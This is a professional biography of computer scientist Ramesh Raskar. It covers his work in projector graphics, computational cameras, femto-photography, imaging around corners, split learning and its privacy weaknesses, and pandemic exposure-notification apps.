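# Ramesh Raskar: a professional biography, from computational imaging to decentralized AI

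## Education, Mitsubishi and the move to MIT

Ramesh Raskar is a computer scientist, inventor and associate professor of media arts and sciences at the MIT Media Lab, an interdisciplinary laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He directs Camera Culture, the research group he founded there in 2008. According to the Media Lab's biography, *Ramesh Raskar*, he also leads Project NANDA, which works on networked AI agents. These agents are AI models that pursue a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using tools and observing the results. He made his reputation earlier, in computational imaging, with cameras that record light as it travels and capture objects hidden around corners.

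Raskar's best-known work before 2008 was in computational imaging and the closely related field of image projection. Computational imaging means designing optics, lighting and software together so that a computer calculates the picture from measurements rather than simply recording it. He later worked on decentralized systems, in which data, computation or control stays with many participants rather than with a single operator.

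### From Pune to North Carolina

Raskar was born in 1970 in Nashik, in the Indian state of Maharashtra, according to *Ramesh Raskar*, a biography from Lemelson-MIT, the program that later gave him its prize for invention. In 1987 he came first among roughly 500,000 students in the state examinations that decide university places. He then studied electronics and telecommunication at the College of Engineering in Pune, according to a 2011 MIT News profile. His first research was in robotics. His MIT Media Lab page lists a prize-winning degree project and a student paper on generating curves for a robot's path, both from 1991.

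Raskar told MIT News that he turned to computer graphics after seeing *Jurassic Park* because he wanted to make similar special effects. Both MIT News and Lemelson-MIT place this in his undergraduate years, which is hard to reconcile with the film's release in 1993, two years after the degree project. He pursued this interest at the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill, which had one of the leading graphics departments in the United States. Some summaries of his career list a master's degree from the University of Iowa before UNC, but neither MIT News nor Lemelson-MIT mentions one.

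At UNC he joined the "Office of the Future" project under his advisers, Henry Fuchs and Greg Welch. Raskar, Welch and colleagues described a room in which projectors replace the office lights. Synchronized cameras record the shape and reflectance of every visible surface, and the projectors then display images on those surfaces. UNC Chapel Hill's *Office of the Future* describes the aim as partly a better everyday display and partly a way for distant people to feel that they share one office. In the Lemelson Foundation's *A Conversation With MIT Media Lab's Ramesh Raskar*, Raskar later described his thesis work as a prototype of the first true 3-D videoconferencing system, in which the perspective changes as the viewer moves.

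The dissertation, *Projector-based Three Dimensional Graphics* (Raskar, 2002), has a narrower subject. It covers projecting images of three-dimensional scenes onto surfaces that need not be flat, and the contributions it lists concern geometry, calibration and blending. Raskar's central idea was that a projector is a camera run backwards, mapping pixels to points in space instead of points to pixels, so the same equations describe both. Given the projector's position and optics, the shape of the surface and the viewer's location, a computer can render the picture the viewer ought to see and warp it to the projector's point of view, which cancels the distortion from an uneven surface.

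Earlier multi-projector rooms avoided this calculation through precise construction. The CAVE, a cube-shaped room with images on its walls, had to be built exactly to its design. With Raskar's method, a user could position the projectors roughly and let a camera measure where the light fell, which eliminated much of the expensive rigging.

### Shader Lamps

The same geometry works for objects as well as walls. *Shader Lamps* (Raskar, Welch and colleagues, 2001) used it to change the apparent surface of a real object. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the lamp and what the surface reflects, so a green sheet under white light can look the same as a white sheet under green light. Projecting an object's color and texture onto a plain white version of it can therefore produce much the same appearance.

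For a point on a matte white surface, the intensity that the projector must supply is

I = L d² / (k cos θ)

Here L is the light that the imagined surface would send toward the viewer, d is the distance from the projector, k is the share of light that the white surface reflects, and θ is the angle at which the beam strikes. The projector sends more light to parts of the object that are farther away or tilted away from it, to compensate. The formula has a solution only where k is above zero for every wavelength in the desired color, so the object has to be neutral and pale.

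The group's showpiece was a wooden model of the Taj Mahal, whose shape they traced with a touch-probe scanner. They worked out where each projector stood by finding which of its pixels lit known features of the model. The software could then render a textured virtual Taj Mahal from the projector's position, correct the brightness with the formula above, and project the result. One projector cannot reach every side, so the beams of two must overlap and fade into each other. This is difficult because a simple fade assumes a smooth surface, but a dome that shadows the roof behind it produces an abrupt seam. In August 2001, Raskar, Welch and Low applied for a patent on a method of weighting overlapping images.

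Raskar and colleagues acknowledged that others had already projected images onto neutral objects. Walt Disney World's "Haunted Mansion" had filmed faces singing on blank busts, and in 1984 the artist Michael Naimark filmed a living room, painted it white and projected the film back onto it. Aligning a single projector by hand for such displays could take hours. The 2001 paper added a calibration method that adapts to the projector's position and a blending method for objects with complicated shapes. The projector's brightness and contrast still limit the range of possible appearances, and white surfaces scatter light onto one another, giving neighboring walls a tint that the real material might not have produced. Shiny highlights also have to shift as the viewer moves, which requires tracking the viewer. Raskar called the wider approach of adding computer graphics to the physical world without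 a headset "spatially augmented reality."

### A camera with four flashes

Raskar had joined Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), the Japanese company's laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, by mid-2001, before he received his doctorate. Lemelson-MIT dates the move to after the doctorate, which would mean 2002 at the earliest, but *Shader Lamps*, from June 2001, and Raskar and Low's *Interacting with Spatially Augmented Reality*, from the same year, both list MERL as his affiliation. In his dissertation's acknowledgments, he also thanks MERL's research director, Joe Marks, for the freedom to finish it there.

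At MERL he began working on cameras as well as projectors. One problem he took up was finding the outlines of objects in a photograph. Software that looks for sudden changes in brightness has trouble telling the edge of a sleeve from a stripe printed on it. *Non-Photorealistic Camera* (Raskar, Tan and colleagues, 2004) avoids this problem by changing the lighting and keeping the edge-finding software simple. Raskar and colleagues date the technique to 2002 on the project's web page.

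A flash to the left of the lens throws a thin shadow along the right side of anything that stands in front of a background. A flash on the right throws one along the left side, and flashes above and below take care of the horizontal edges. The camera takes one picture without flash and one with each of the four. The software then proceeds as follows:

1. It subtracts the picture without flash from the other four, which removes the room's own lighting.
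2. It builds a composite from the brightest of the four values at every pixel. A spot in shadow under one flash is usually lit under another, so the composite has almost no shadows.
3. It divides each flash picture by the composite. A dark stripe is dark in both, and the ratio stays near 1. In a shadow the ratio drops toward 0.
4. It scans each ratio picture in the direction away from that flash, marks an object edge wherever the value falls from lit to shadowed, and merges the four sets of marks.

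The method does not require a three-dimensional model of the scene, but it has trouble with thin objects. Moving the flash farther from the lens makes the shadow wider and easier to detect, but the shadow separates from any object narrower than B(z₂ − z₁)/z₂, where B is the distance from flash to lens, z₁ the distance to the object and z₂ the distance to the background. With a flash 10 centimeters from the lens, an object one meter away and a wall at two meters, the threshold is 5 centimeters, so the method would fail on a plant stem. To address this, the group added a second set of flashes closer to the lens.

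Their prototype used a 4-megapixel Canon camera and took two seconds per picture, plus another five on a desktop computer to find the edges. It drew clear outlines of a car engine, a bone and a potted plant, whose nearly uniform colors made a standard edge detector do badly. They also tried it on an endoscope, with the lights a millimeter from the camera. The method does not work on glass and mirrors, or on distant scenes or in bright sun, where the flash adds too little light. Raskar and his colleagues mostly compared results by showing pictures side by side, and they conceded that the usefulness of such stylized images is often hard to quantify. When Raskar showed live video at Siggraph, the main computer graphics conference, the animator of A-ha's "Take on Me" video told him that a single frame used to take an hour.

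### A shutter that flutters

The second invention deals with motion blur. A moving object smears across the picture while the shutter is open. If it smears over 100 pixels, each recorded value is the average of 100 neighboring points on the object. Stripes that repeat every 100 pixels, or every 50, average out to even gray, and no later calculation can restore them because the photograph contains no record of them. Other details survive faintly, but amplifying them also amplifies the noise.

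Raskar, Agrawal and Tumblin (2006), in *Coded Exposure Photography*, opened and closed the shutter in an irregular pattern during a single exposure. The smear then has irregular gaps, and with a well-chosen pattern no stripe spacing cancels out. They divided a 200-millisecond exposure into 52 slices of about four milliseconds, half of them open and half closed. With the first and last slices open, there are about 120 trillion such patterns. They tested some three million by computer and picked one that preserved even its weakest spatial frequency (fineness of detail) well and treated the different frequencies as evenly as possible. It did better than codes borrowed from X-ray astronomy, which had looked like the obvious choice. Those codes' good properties hold for patterns that wrap around on themselves, and a smeared object does not wrap around.

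The sharp picture can then be recovered with ordinary linear algebra. The blurred values B and the unknown sharp values X are related by B = AX, plus noise, where each column of the matrix A contains the shutter pattern shifted one pixel from the previous column. A least-squares fit gives X. For an object 300 pixels long, Raskar and colleagues calculated that undoing an ordinary blur could multiply the variance of the noise by as much as 9,271, compared with 78 for the fluttered shutter. Tests on photographs of a toy train and passing cars confirmed the advantage, and the same 52-slice code worked for blurs from 27 to 300 pixels long.

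The method loses half the light because the shutter is closed half the time. The user also has to outline the blurred region and specify the direction and length of the motion. The method failed on highlights on a transparent teapot. When an object travels farther than its own length, the background mixes into every blurred pixel and the equations no longer have a unique solution. Measuring the blur remained an open problem for some time, and Agrawal and Xu were still working on it at MERL after Raskar had left. In *Coded Exposure Deblurring* (2009), they looked for codes that would make a blur easy to estimate as well as to reverse.

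### Products, and the reasons for leaving

Raskar said in 2011 that each camera was the subject of a large development project at Mitsubishi, but neither had clearly become a product by the time of the MIT News profile. The projectors got further. He described a low-cost dome display, of the kind used in flight simulators, as one of the few MERL research projects to yield an original commercial product. On his own page, he says it was named one of the year's ten best new products in a Japanese newspaper's awards, and he lists several multi-projector displays under "product impact". Most of this is Raskar's own account, and it doesn't include sales figures.

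His work on projectors also earned him his first prominent honor. MIT Technology Review's *Ramesh Raskar* records his selection in 2004 for the TR100, its list of innovators under 35, for large displays that seamlessly combine images from several projectors. (MIT News incorrectly dates the award to 2003.) Lemelson-MIT attributes 40 patents to his research at MERL. The Lemelson Foundation counted more than 75 patents in total in 2016, and a June 2026 copy of his MIT Media Lab biography gives over 100 in the United States alone.

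Raskar was a senior research scientist at MERL by 2005, according to the dated biographies in ACM SIGGRAPH's *Ramesh Raskar*. He left for the Media Lab in the spring of 2008, for less pay and longer hours. About three years later, he told MIT News that people at an industrial laboratory appreciate inventions only in fields that everybody already understands, and "what I'm really passionate about is creating whole new fields." Xconomy's *MERL Looking Haggard*, written before he had gone, reported that two other researchers were leaving at the same time, which he did not mention. The outlet had been reporting on a run of departures since July. His explanation may still be true, but MERL may also have become an easier place to leave.

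He took with him two projects he had conceived at MERL. One was a garment with sensors and small actuators that would nudge its wearer toward the right movement, in a golf swing or in therapy after a stroke. By 2011 it had progressed more slowly than he expected. The other was the camera that sees around corners. It may have grown partly out of his work on the fluttering shutter, since MIT News' *Superhuman vision* (2014) reports that his methods for removing motion blur suggested new ways to analyze how light travels.

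## Femto-photography and the honors it brought

Light travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. An ordinary camera adds up all the light that arrives while the shutter is open, so its pictures don't record when the light arrived. At the Media Lab, Raskar's group assembled equipment fast enough to record this timing. They used it to film a pulse of light crossing a tabletop and to work out the shapes of objects hidden from both the camera and the laser. The film came out first, in December 2011, and caused a stir, according to MIT News. But the group had designed the equipment to image objects around corners, the project Raskar had brought with him from MERL.

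### Filming a pulse of light

The group called the filming technique femto-photography, after the femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. In *Femto-Photography* (2013), Velten, Wu and colleagues described using a laser that emitted 75 million pulses a second. Each pulse lasted 50 femtoseconds, forming a sheet of light about 0.015 millimeters thick. The group sent the pulses straight through a cloudy liquid for some scenes and aimed them at a diffuser for others, which spread each pulse over the whole scene as an expanding sphere.

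The detector was a streak camera, an instrument that chemists use to see how the light from a sample changes over time. Light enters through a narrow slit and knocks electrons loose from a plate behind it. The electrons pass through an electric field that changes very rapidly, so the late ones bend farther than the early ones. MIT News' *Trillion-frame-per-second video* explains that the resulting picture has one dimension of space, along the slit, and one of time. The camera covers a single horizontal line of the scene for a nanosecond or a little more.

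A single pulse gives far too little light for this. Velten and colleagues estimated that even with a 100-watt bulb lighting the table, only about one photon would reach the sensor in two picoseconds (trillionths of a second). To collect enough light, the camera spent about six seconds on each line of the scene, averaging the light from 450 million pulses. A slowly turning mirror moved the view down the scene, and all 600 lines took about an hour. Software stacked the 600 pictures into a block with two dimensions of space and one of time. Each frame of the film is a slice through the block at one instant.

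Each line of a frame thus comes from different pulses, fired minutes apart, and Raskar called the system "the world's slowest fastest camera." The lines fit together only if every pulse behaves the same way, as it does in a bottle of water clouded with milk but would not in a bursting balloon. Physics Today's *MIT's light-tracking camera* (2011) also noted that the technique captures only events that people can re-create precisely many times.

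The "trillion frames per second" of the headlines is an effective rate, the inverse of the time that one frame covers. By the group's own figures, the rate was closer to half a trillion. The shortest frames lasted 1.85 picoseconds, in which light moves about half a millimeter. The bottle scene needed a longer time span, and *Imaging the Propagation of Light Through Scenes at Picosecond Resolution*, a later version of the 2013 paper, gives 5.07 picoseconds per frame for it, or about 200 billion frames per second. The lab's project page, *Trillion Frames Per Second Camera*, uses the trillion figure but also says that light moves about 0.6 millimeters per frame, which takes two picoseconds and therefore also implies a rate of half a trillion.

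At such speeds the raw film shows events in the wrong order, because the camera registers an event only when its light arrives, and light from the far side of the table takes longer. In the bottle film, bright patterns on the table seemed to move toward the bottle instead of away from it. To correct this, the group moved each point's record earlier by ηz/c, where z is the point's distance from the camera, c is the speed of light, and η is the refractive index of the medium (about 1 for air). An extra 10 centimeters of distance shifts the record by a third of a nanosecond, and the whole film may last only one nanosecond.

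The corrected films showed events nobody could have seen directly. A toy alien in front of a mirror lights up while the mirror is still dark, and its reflection forms a moment later. A tomato keeps glowing after the pulse has passed because light scatters under its skin, while a roll of tape beside it darkens quickly. Raskar hoped to examine tissue and manufactured materials in this way, "like ultrasound with light." The prototype was not close to doing this. Its detector worked best with visible light at 500 nanometers, but the laser emitted infrared light at 795 nanometers, which was one reason a film took an hour.

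Nils Abramson, of Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology, recorded light in flight before Raskar's group did. In 1978 he made a hologram of a pulse striking a white screen, and his method eventually reached 100 billion frames per second. It required coherent light, whose waves stay in step, and light loses its coherence as it bounces around a scene. Abramson told MIT News that a method using ordinary light was much better, and that he had felt rather alone in the field and was glad of the company.

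### Seeing around a corner

MIT Media Lab's *Looking Around Corners* explains the second system using the example of a room with an open door. The user aims the laser at the door, which scatters some of the light into the room. A little of that light bounces back to the door and then to the camera. Raskar has compared this to hearing an echo.

Raskar had already tried the idea with Ahmed Kirmani and others. In *Looking Around the corner using Transient Imaging* (2009), Kirmani, Hutchison and colleagues laid out a theory of what the timing of returning light reveals about a scene, and tested it with a femtosecond laser and fast photodetectors. They could recover a hidden row of patches, like a simple barcode, if the patches were well apart and they knew which returning pulse came from which patch. By 2011 Kirmani and colleagues could also recover a black-and-white pattern if they knew the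 position of the plane it was on. In *Recovering Three-dimensional Shape Around a Corner using Ultrafast Time-of-Flight Imaging*, published in *Nature Communications* in March 2012, Velten, Willwacher and colleagues reconstructed solid shapes without this knowledge.

The light's path has four legs: from the laser to a spot on a wall, from the wall to the hidden object, from the object back to another point on the wall, and from there to the camera. The group measured the visible part of the scene beforehand, so they knew the lengths of the first and last legs. Light that arrives 10 nanoseconds after the pulse left the laser has traveled 3 meters. If the known legs add up to 2 meters, the trip from the wall to the object and back is 1 meter.

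Many positions fit that distance. They lie on an ellipsoid, a surface like a stretched ball, made up of all the points whose distances from the laser spot and the observed point on the wall add up to 1 meter. If the laser spot and the observed point are 20 centimeters apart, the object could be 49 centimeters straight out from the midpoint between them, or anywhere else on the part of the ellipsoid in front of the wall. Light arriving at another point on the wall gives a second ellipsoid. A third is enough to determine the position, as long as there is no noise and all three signals came from the same spot on the object.

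The whole surface of a real object returns light, so the echoes overlap and the camera's recording doesn't show which part of the object each echo came from. Velten and colleagues therefore counted every measurement toward all the places it could have come from. They divided the hidden space into cubes 1.7 millimeters across. For each cube, they calculated when its light would have reached each point on the observed line, added up the brightness recorded at those moments, and corrected for the loss of light with distance. Cubes on the real surface have the highest totals because many ellipsoids cross there. The totals vary so smoothly that the shape barely shows, so a final step takes the second derivative in the depth direction to bring out the peaks. CT scanners use the same general method, known as filtered backprojection.

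An ordinary camera cannot do this. When the group pointed one at the wall and used a continuous laser as the light source, the hidden figure made the wall slightly brighter but left no visible structure on it. They calculated that a typical small change in the hidden shape would change the measured brightness by only 0.003 percent without timing, compared with about 1 percent with it.

The experiment was small. A panel 40 centimeters high and 25 wide, coated in matte white paint, served as the wall, and the hidden object was a mannequin about 20 centimeters tall, placed about 25 centimeters from it. The laser lit about 60 spots in turn. The reconstruction correctly showed the mannequin's left leg and right arm closer to the wall than the rest of the body. MIT News called the images "blurry but easily recognizable."

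Velten and colleagues reported that, in a hidden space of 40 by 40 by 40 centimeters, they could resolve a shift of 0.4 millimeters toward or away from the wall and details of 0.5 to 1 centimeter parallel to it. The depth precision is better than the camera's effective time resolution of 15 picoseconds would suggest. Light travels 4.5 millimeters in that time, or a little over 2 millimeters each way on a trip out and back. The finer precision is possible because the middle of a blurred pulse can be located more precisely than the width of the blur.

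Distance severely limited the method. The signal falls with the square of the product of the lengths of the two hidden legs of the light's path, so doubling both leaves one-sixteenth of the light. Collecting the light took 5 to 20 seconds for each of the 60 laser spots, or 5 to 20 minutes in total. The method worked for matte surfaces but had trouble with shiny ones and with slopes steeper than about 45 degrees, and it could not recover any part of the object that faced away from the wall. Some false points kept appearing in the same places. For most of the published reconstructions, the group saved computing time by using separate measurements of the object to decide where the software should search. They confirmed that a coarse scan of the whole space, without those measurements, gave the same shapes.

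Raskar led the project, but much of the credit belongs to others. Andreas Velten, then a postdoctoral researcher in his group, conceived the method with him and carried out the experiments in the laboratory of the MIT chemist Moungi Bawendi. Bawendi helped design the experiments and provided the laser and streak camera, together worth $250,000. Thomas Willwacher, a mathematician at Harvard, and Otkrist Gupta, a graduate student of Raskar's, worked with them on the algorithm, and Ashok Veeraraghavan of Rice University helped implement it. Andrew Fitzgibbon, a computer vision researcher at Microsoft, told MIT News that the mathematics built on existing work in computer graphics and that the real innovation was the audacity to try it. That audacity seems to have been largely Raskar's, since specialists in ultrafast optics had told him four years earlier that using femtosecond lasers on room-sized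 scenes was "totally ridiculous."

### Cheaper sensors and many more groups

Raskar told the Lemelson Foundation that dozens of teams were working on femto-photography by 2016, and that he expected the big breakthroughs to come from them. Some had already replaced the streak camera with cheaper devices, though with much coarser timing.

In 2018, Matthew O'Toole, David Lindell and Gordon Wetzstein made a major advance in the mathematics. They aimed the laser and the detector at the same spot on the wall, so the two fixed points of the ellipsoid coincide and it becomes a sphere. After a change of variables, the measurements equal the hidden shape blurred by one fixed pattern, and a computer can undo such a blur quickly. Others have extended the range, and *Non-Line-of-Sight imaging using raster scanning at NIR wavelength* (2026) cites a demonstration over 1.43 kilometers. Researchers are still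 working to reduce the time and memory the computation needs, as the title of *Fast and Memory-efficient Non-line-of-sight Imaging with Quasi-Fresnel Transform* (2025) indicates.

No single group clearly leads the field, though Velten has a strong claim, and so do O'Toole, Lindell and Wetzstein. Velten now runs an active-imaging group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to the university's *The New Science of Seeing Around Corners*. Raskar's group remains active, but it now builds on their work as well as its own. Its 2026 method for phones starts from the 2018 mathematics.

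The group has recently aimed to make the technique cheap. Many phones and robots already carry lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. These sensors also pick up faint echoes from hidden objects, but normally discard them and report only the distance to the nearest surface. For *DENALI*, Behari, Rivero and colleagues (2026) made 72,000 recordings with a lidar module that costs about $10, using 30 printed shapes in two sizes, each at 100 positions. The sensor is too crude for conventional reconstruction, so the recordings were made to train machine-learning models to infer an object's position, shape and size from the echoes.

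In April 2026 Behari and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated practical imaging around corners on consumer lidar. A month later, in *Imaging Hidden Objects with Consumer LiDAR via Motion Induced Sampling*, their colleagues Somasundaram, Young and others (2026) presented what they called the first such demonstrations, using off-the-shelf hardware costing under $100. A single frame from a phone-grade sensor of about 100 pixels is too noisy to use, so they combined many frames taken as the camera or the object moved. They reconstructed still objects, tracked moving ones, including a pair of hands, and used a hidden landmark to work out the camera's position.

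Both projects made the task easier than it would be in a street or a burning building. They covered their objects in retroreflective material, which sends light back the way it came. This helps when the laser and detector are aimed at the same spot, but it caused problems in 2012 because the camera was looking at a different part of the wall from the laser. Matte objects also worked for Somasundaram and colleagues, though less well, and each of their demonstrations assumed that two of three things were already known: the object's shape, its motion and the camera's position. Other engineers are trying radio waves instead of light. Northeastern Global News' *These Northeastern professors are 'sculpting' radio waves* (2026) describes work for the US Army on radar that detects objects around corners, which could also make cars safer.

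### EyeNetra and the honors

Camera Culture's research also led to EyeNetra, an eye-testing venture that Raskar co-founded for places far from an optician. The user looks into a binocular device attached to a phone and responds to cues on the screen, and the system uses those responses to calculate a prescription for glasses.

Before the famous film, Raskar received a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2009, which supports promising scientists early in their careers. In 2010 he received a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Velten and colleagues list that grant among the funding for the corner camera.

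The largest of these honors was the $500,000 Lemelson-MIT Prize in 2016, for mid-career inventors who also encourage others to invent. Laser Focus World's *Lemelson-MIT Prize goes to imaging scientist Ramesh Raskar* (2016), based on an MIT announcement, cites the low-cost eye tests, a camera that reads the pages of a closed book, and femto-photography, which it describes as "in development for commercialization." Dorothy Lemelson, who chaired the foundation that funds the prize, spoke of femto-photography's "potential to transform industries", so the award was based partly on expected future uses.

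Raskar planned to spend part of the money on REDX, short for "rethinking design engineering execution." In its clubs, high school and college students meet once a week for ten weeks to look for problems worth solving and then test possible solutions. He told the Lemelson Foundation that clubs already existed on almost every continent. In 2017 ACM SIGGRAPH, the professional society for computer graphics, gave him its Computer Graphics Achievement Award for his work on computational photography and the behavior of light in a scene, and for applying that work to social problems.

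## Split learning and PathCheck: using data without collecting it

A neural network that reads medical images needs many examples to learn from. Most hospitals have too few, and privacy rules often prevent them from pooling what they have. Raskar and Otkrist Gupta, the graduate student who had helped with the corner camera's algorithm, proposed leaving the data at each hospital and dividing the computation instead. In 2020, Raskar applied the same principle to phones, to warn people who had been near somebody with COVID-19.

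### How split learning works

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the one before. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, cut this chain in two. The owner of the data keeps the first few layers, and a server with more computing power keeps the rest. This is split learning, which Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, adapted to hospitals. One training step on a batch of scans works like this:

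1. The hospital runs the scans through its own layers. The last of these, the "cut layer," produces a set of numbers called activations.
2. The hospital sends the server the activations and the correct diagnoses, known as labels.
3. The server runs the activations through its layers to get a prediction, and measures the error against the labels.
4. The server works backward through its layers, calculating how to adjust each one to reduce the error.
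5. The server sends back the gradient at the cut layer, which shows how the error would change if each activation rose slightly.
6. The hospital uses this gradient to adjust its own layers.

The scans stay in the hospital, and the server doesn't see the hospital's layers. Dividing the work need not make the network any worse. If x stands for the scans, w for the adjustable weights in the hospital's layers, z for the activations and E for the error, the hospital needs to know how E changes with w. The chain rule of calculus gives

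∂E/∂w = (∂E/∂z) (∂z/∂w)

The server supplies the first factor and the hospital calculates the second, so the result is the same as if one machine had trained the whole network. Multiple hospitals take turns training, each starting with a copy of the previous hospital's latest hospital-side weights. Gupta and Raskar tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The split network classified 92.43 percent correctly, compared with 92.45 percent for a network trained the ordinary way.

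Diagnoses are sensitive too, so both papers describe a version in which the labels stay in the hospital. The server sends the output of its layers back to the hospital, which holds the final layers and measures the error. Activations and gradients then travel in both directions between the hospital and the server, which doubles the traffic.

The main alternative is federated learning, in which every participant trains a complete copy of the network and a server combines the changes. Split learning requires far less computing from each participant. With 100 participants, Vepakomma and colleagues put the load on each at 0.15 trillion operations, against 29.4 trillion for federated learning. Compared with federated learning, split learning halved each participant's data traffic when there were 500 participants, from 2.4 gigabytes to 1.2, but doubled it when there were 100, from 3 gigabytes to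 6.

In *Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare* (2019), Poirot, Vepakomma and colleagues tested the method on medical images. The group, which included Raskar and researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, used 9,000 photographs of the retina to train a network to tell normal eyes from abnormal ones. They set aside a quarter of the photographs for testing and divided the rest equally among as many as 50 simulated clinics. With 50 clinics, each had about 135 photographs. A clinic training alone reached an accuracy of 0.588, and the 50 training together through split learning reached 0.859, close to the 0.888 the same setup reached with all the data at a single clinic. With only two clinics, training together made no difference to accuracy.

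The experiment was easier than real cooperation between hospitals would be, because Poirot and colleagues divided one collection at random and so gave every clinic a similar mix of images. Real hospitals differ in their patients and equipment. They also left a comparison with federated learning on medical images for later work, so their result is better evidence for cooperation in general than for split learning.

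### What the activations reveal

Privacy was a main reason for using split learning, but the original argument that it protected privacy was weak. Gupta and Raskar wrote that a rigorous analysis was beyond the scope of their paper and offered a counting argument instead. They reasoned that the server would have to discover the hospital's weights to decode the activations. The N outputs of a fully connected layer can be ordered in N! ways without changing what the network does, and the server would have to search through these orderings. With 4,096 outputs and one attempt per second, the search would take longer than the age of the universe.

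However, an attacker can reconstruct a scan without the weights, because a server can learn a function that turns activations back into something close to the original. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) showed that a dishonest server can make this easier by replacing the gradient for the agreed task with one that steers the hospital's layers toward an encoding the server can already reverse. The server needs some data of the same general kind, such as other people's faces if the private data is faces, but it doesn't need to know the design of the hospital's layers or even the purpose of the network. Pasquini and colleagues recovered private training examples this way and concluded that splitting a network offers little more than "security through obscurity."

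Raskar's group had also been working on leakage. *NoPeek* (2020) describes a defense that trains the network both to predict correctly and to reduce the distance correlation between the raw data and the activations. Distance correlation measures how strongly two sets of values depend on each other, from 0 for complete independence to a maximum of 1. In one test it fell from 0.6 to 0.22, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Some dependence remained, however, and a low figure for a whole dataset doesn't guarantee that nobody can reconstruct a particular patient's scan. Pasquini and colleagues reported that their attack could get around defenses others had designed for split learning.

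Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, reviewed the attacks and defenses that followed. Because reconstruction has worked on many kinds of networks and data, they concluded that the privacy risks "are built into the way SL operates." They found a price attached to each of the main defenses:

- Encryption that allows the server to compute on data it cannot read gives strong protection, but takes a great deal of computing and communication.
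- Adding random noise to the activations is cheaper, but makes the network less accurate. In one study they cite, noise alone did not stop the kind of attack that Pasquini and colleagues had devised.
- Methods like NoPeek usually cost little accuracy, but they reduce leakage without fully preventing it.

Most of this work also assumes a server that is curious but follows the rules, which a server sending false gradients does not.

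Researchers disagree about how much the dishonest server matters in practice. *LightSplit* (2026) treats it as the lesser threat because participants can detect the false gradients. But detection is not reliable. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the server returns correct gradients for examples that look like tests and false ones for the rest. Some newer attacks work just as well when the server follows the training protocol and only analyzes the activations it receives.

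Researchers now also use split learning to adapt large language models to private text. It suits organizations that lack the hardware to train such a model themselves and don't want to upload their documents. Label leakage is especially serious here because a language model learns by predicting the next word, so the labels are the text itself, shifted by one place. Anyone who recovers them has recovered the document. Keeping the labels on the organization's own machines helps, but Liu and colleagues note that the gradients still carry information about them. Privacy protection has failed in at least one deployed system. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of that system, which used decoy data as part of its protection. The returned gradients revealed which data were decoys, and the system's own privacy check had missed the leak.

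Medical research continues too, some of it still with simulated participants. *Decentralized EEG-based detection of major depressive disorder* assumes three clients, each holding part of a collection of brain recordings. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) tests a new way of disguising medical images at the split, against attackers who use activations from the first round of training and don't adapt their methods in later rounds. Split learning is well established as a way to save participants computing power, but it needs a further defense to protect patients' data. Nobody has yet found one that is strong, takes little computing power and preserves the model's accuracy.

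### Safe Paths

Health workers trace an infection by asking the patient whom he or she has met, then warning those people. This is slow, patients forget, and they can't name the stranger who sat beside them on a bus. By March 2020, several governments were using phones to help. Raskar, Schunemann and colleagues (2020), in *Apps Gone Rogue*, argued that phones could speed up tracing considerably, but that the first generation of tools had also exposed people's private lives and extended mass surveillance. They identified four existing ways of sharing information about exposure:

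| Method | Who receives what | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | The public learns where infected people have been | South Korea's text messages | Neighbors may identify the patient, and customers may avoid the places |
| Selective broadcasting | Only a chosen group, such as people in one area, receives the information | KatWarn, a German emergency app | The same, and the sender may learn where users are |
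| Unicasting | Only people who were close to an infected person receive a warning | China's system | The government needs data on everybody's movements |
| Participatory sharing | Infected people publish their own movements voluntarily | None given | Nobody can easily check for false reports |

The harm was already visible in South Korea, where the official messages set off rumors about patients' affairs and plastic surgery. Fraudsters there demanded money from shopkeepers by threatening to claim falsely that they had visited the shop while infected.

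Raskar and his colleagues offered their own app, Private Kit: Safe Paths, as a better compromise. It kept a log of the phone's location on the phone itself. Users who tested positive could choose to give their log to health officials, who would remove identifying details and publish the rest. In the second phase of the plan, other people's phones would download these redacted trails and compare them with their own logs, so users could find out whether they had crossed paths with an infected person without telling anyone where they had been. The third phase would remove the health authority from the exchange.

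Raskar and colleagues wrote that Safe Paths "eliminates the risk of government surveillance." At most, that was true for users who stayed healthy, because in the first phase infected users who took part still gave officials a detailed record of their movements. Raskar and colleagues acknowledged that there was a small chance the public could identify someone from a redacted trail, and that even an area 100 meters square might point to a particular business. They rated their app's accuracy as "high" and that of broadcasting as "limited," but reported no field test to support the comparison.

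### From GPS to Bluetooth

Accuracy was a serious problem for Safe Paths, which relied on GPS. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defined a close contact as someone who had been within 6 feet of an infected person for a total of 15 minutes in a day. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Exposure Notification* (2021), GPS locates a phone only to within about 16 feet outdoors, and is less accurate indoors and near buildings. Two phones side by side could therefore appear to be 32 feet apart. Precise GPS tracking also drains the battery, and its record of where people go may reveal a visit to a clinic or a place of worship.

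Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects phones to wireless headphones, avoids recording places at all. A phone can estimate how far away another one is from how much the signal has weakened on the way. The estimate is rough, but it concerns the distance between two people, which is what matters for infection. In May 2020 Google and Apple released a joint Bluetooth system for exposure notification, a service that warns people who were near someone later found to be infected, without naming anyone. It works as follows:

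1. Each phone creates a new random key every day and uses it to generate identifiers, which change every few minutes.
2. The phone broadcasts its current identifier over Bluetooth. Other phones nearby store it, along with the strength of the signal.
3. When a user tests positive, the health authority sends him or her a verification code. Users who choose to enter the code upload their recent daily keys, typically from the past 14 days, to a server.
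4. Every phone regularly downloads the keys of infected users and checks them against the identifiers it has stored.
5. If there is a match, the phone estimates the risk from the length of the contact, the distance and the stage of the infection. It displays a warning if the risk exceeds a threshold set by the health authority.

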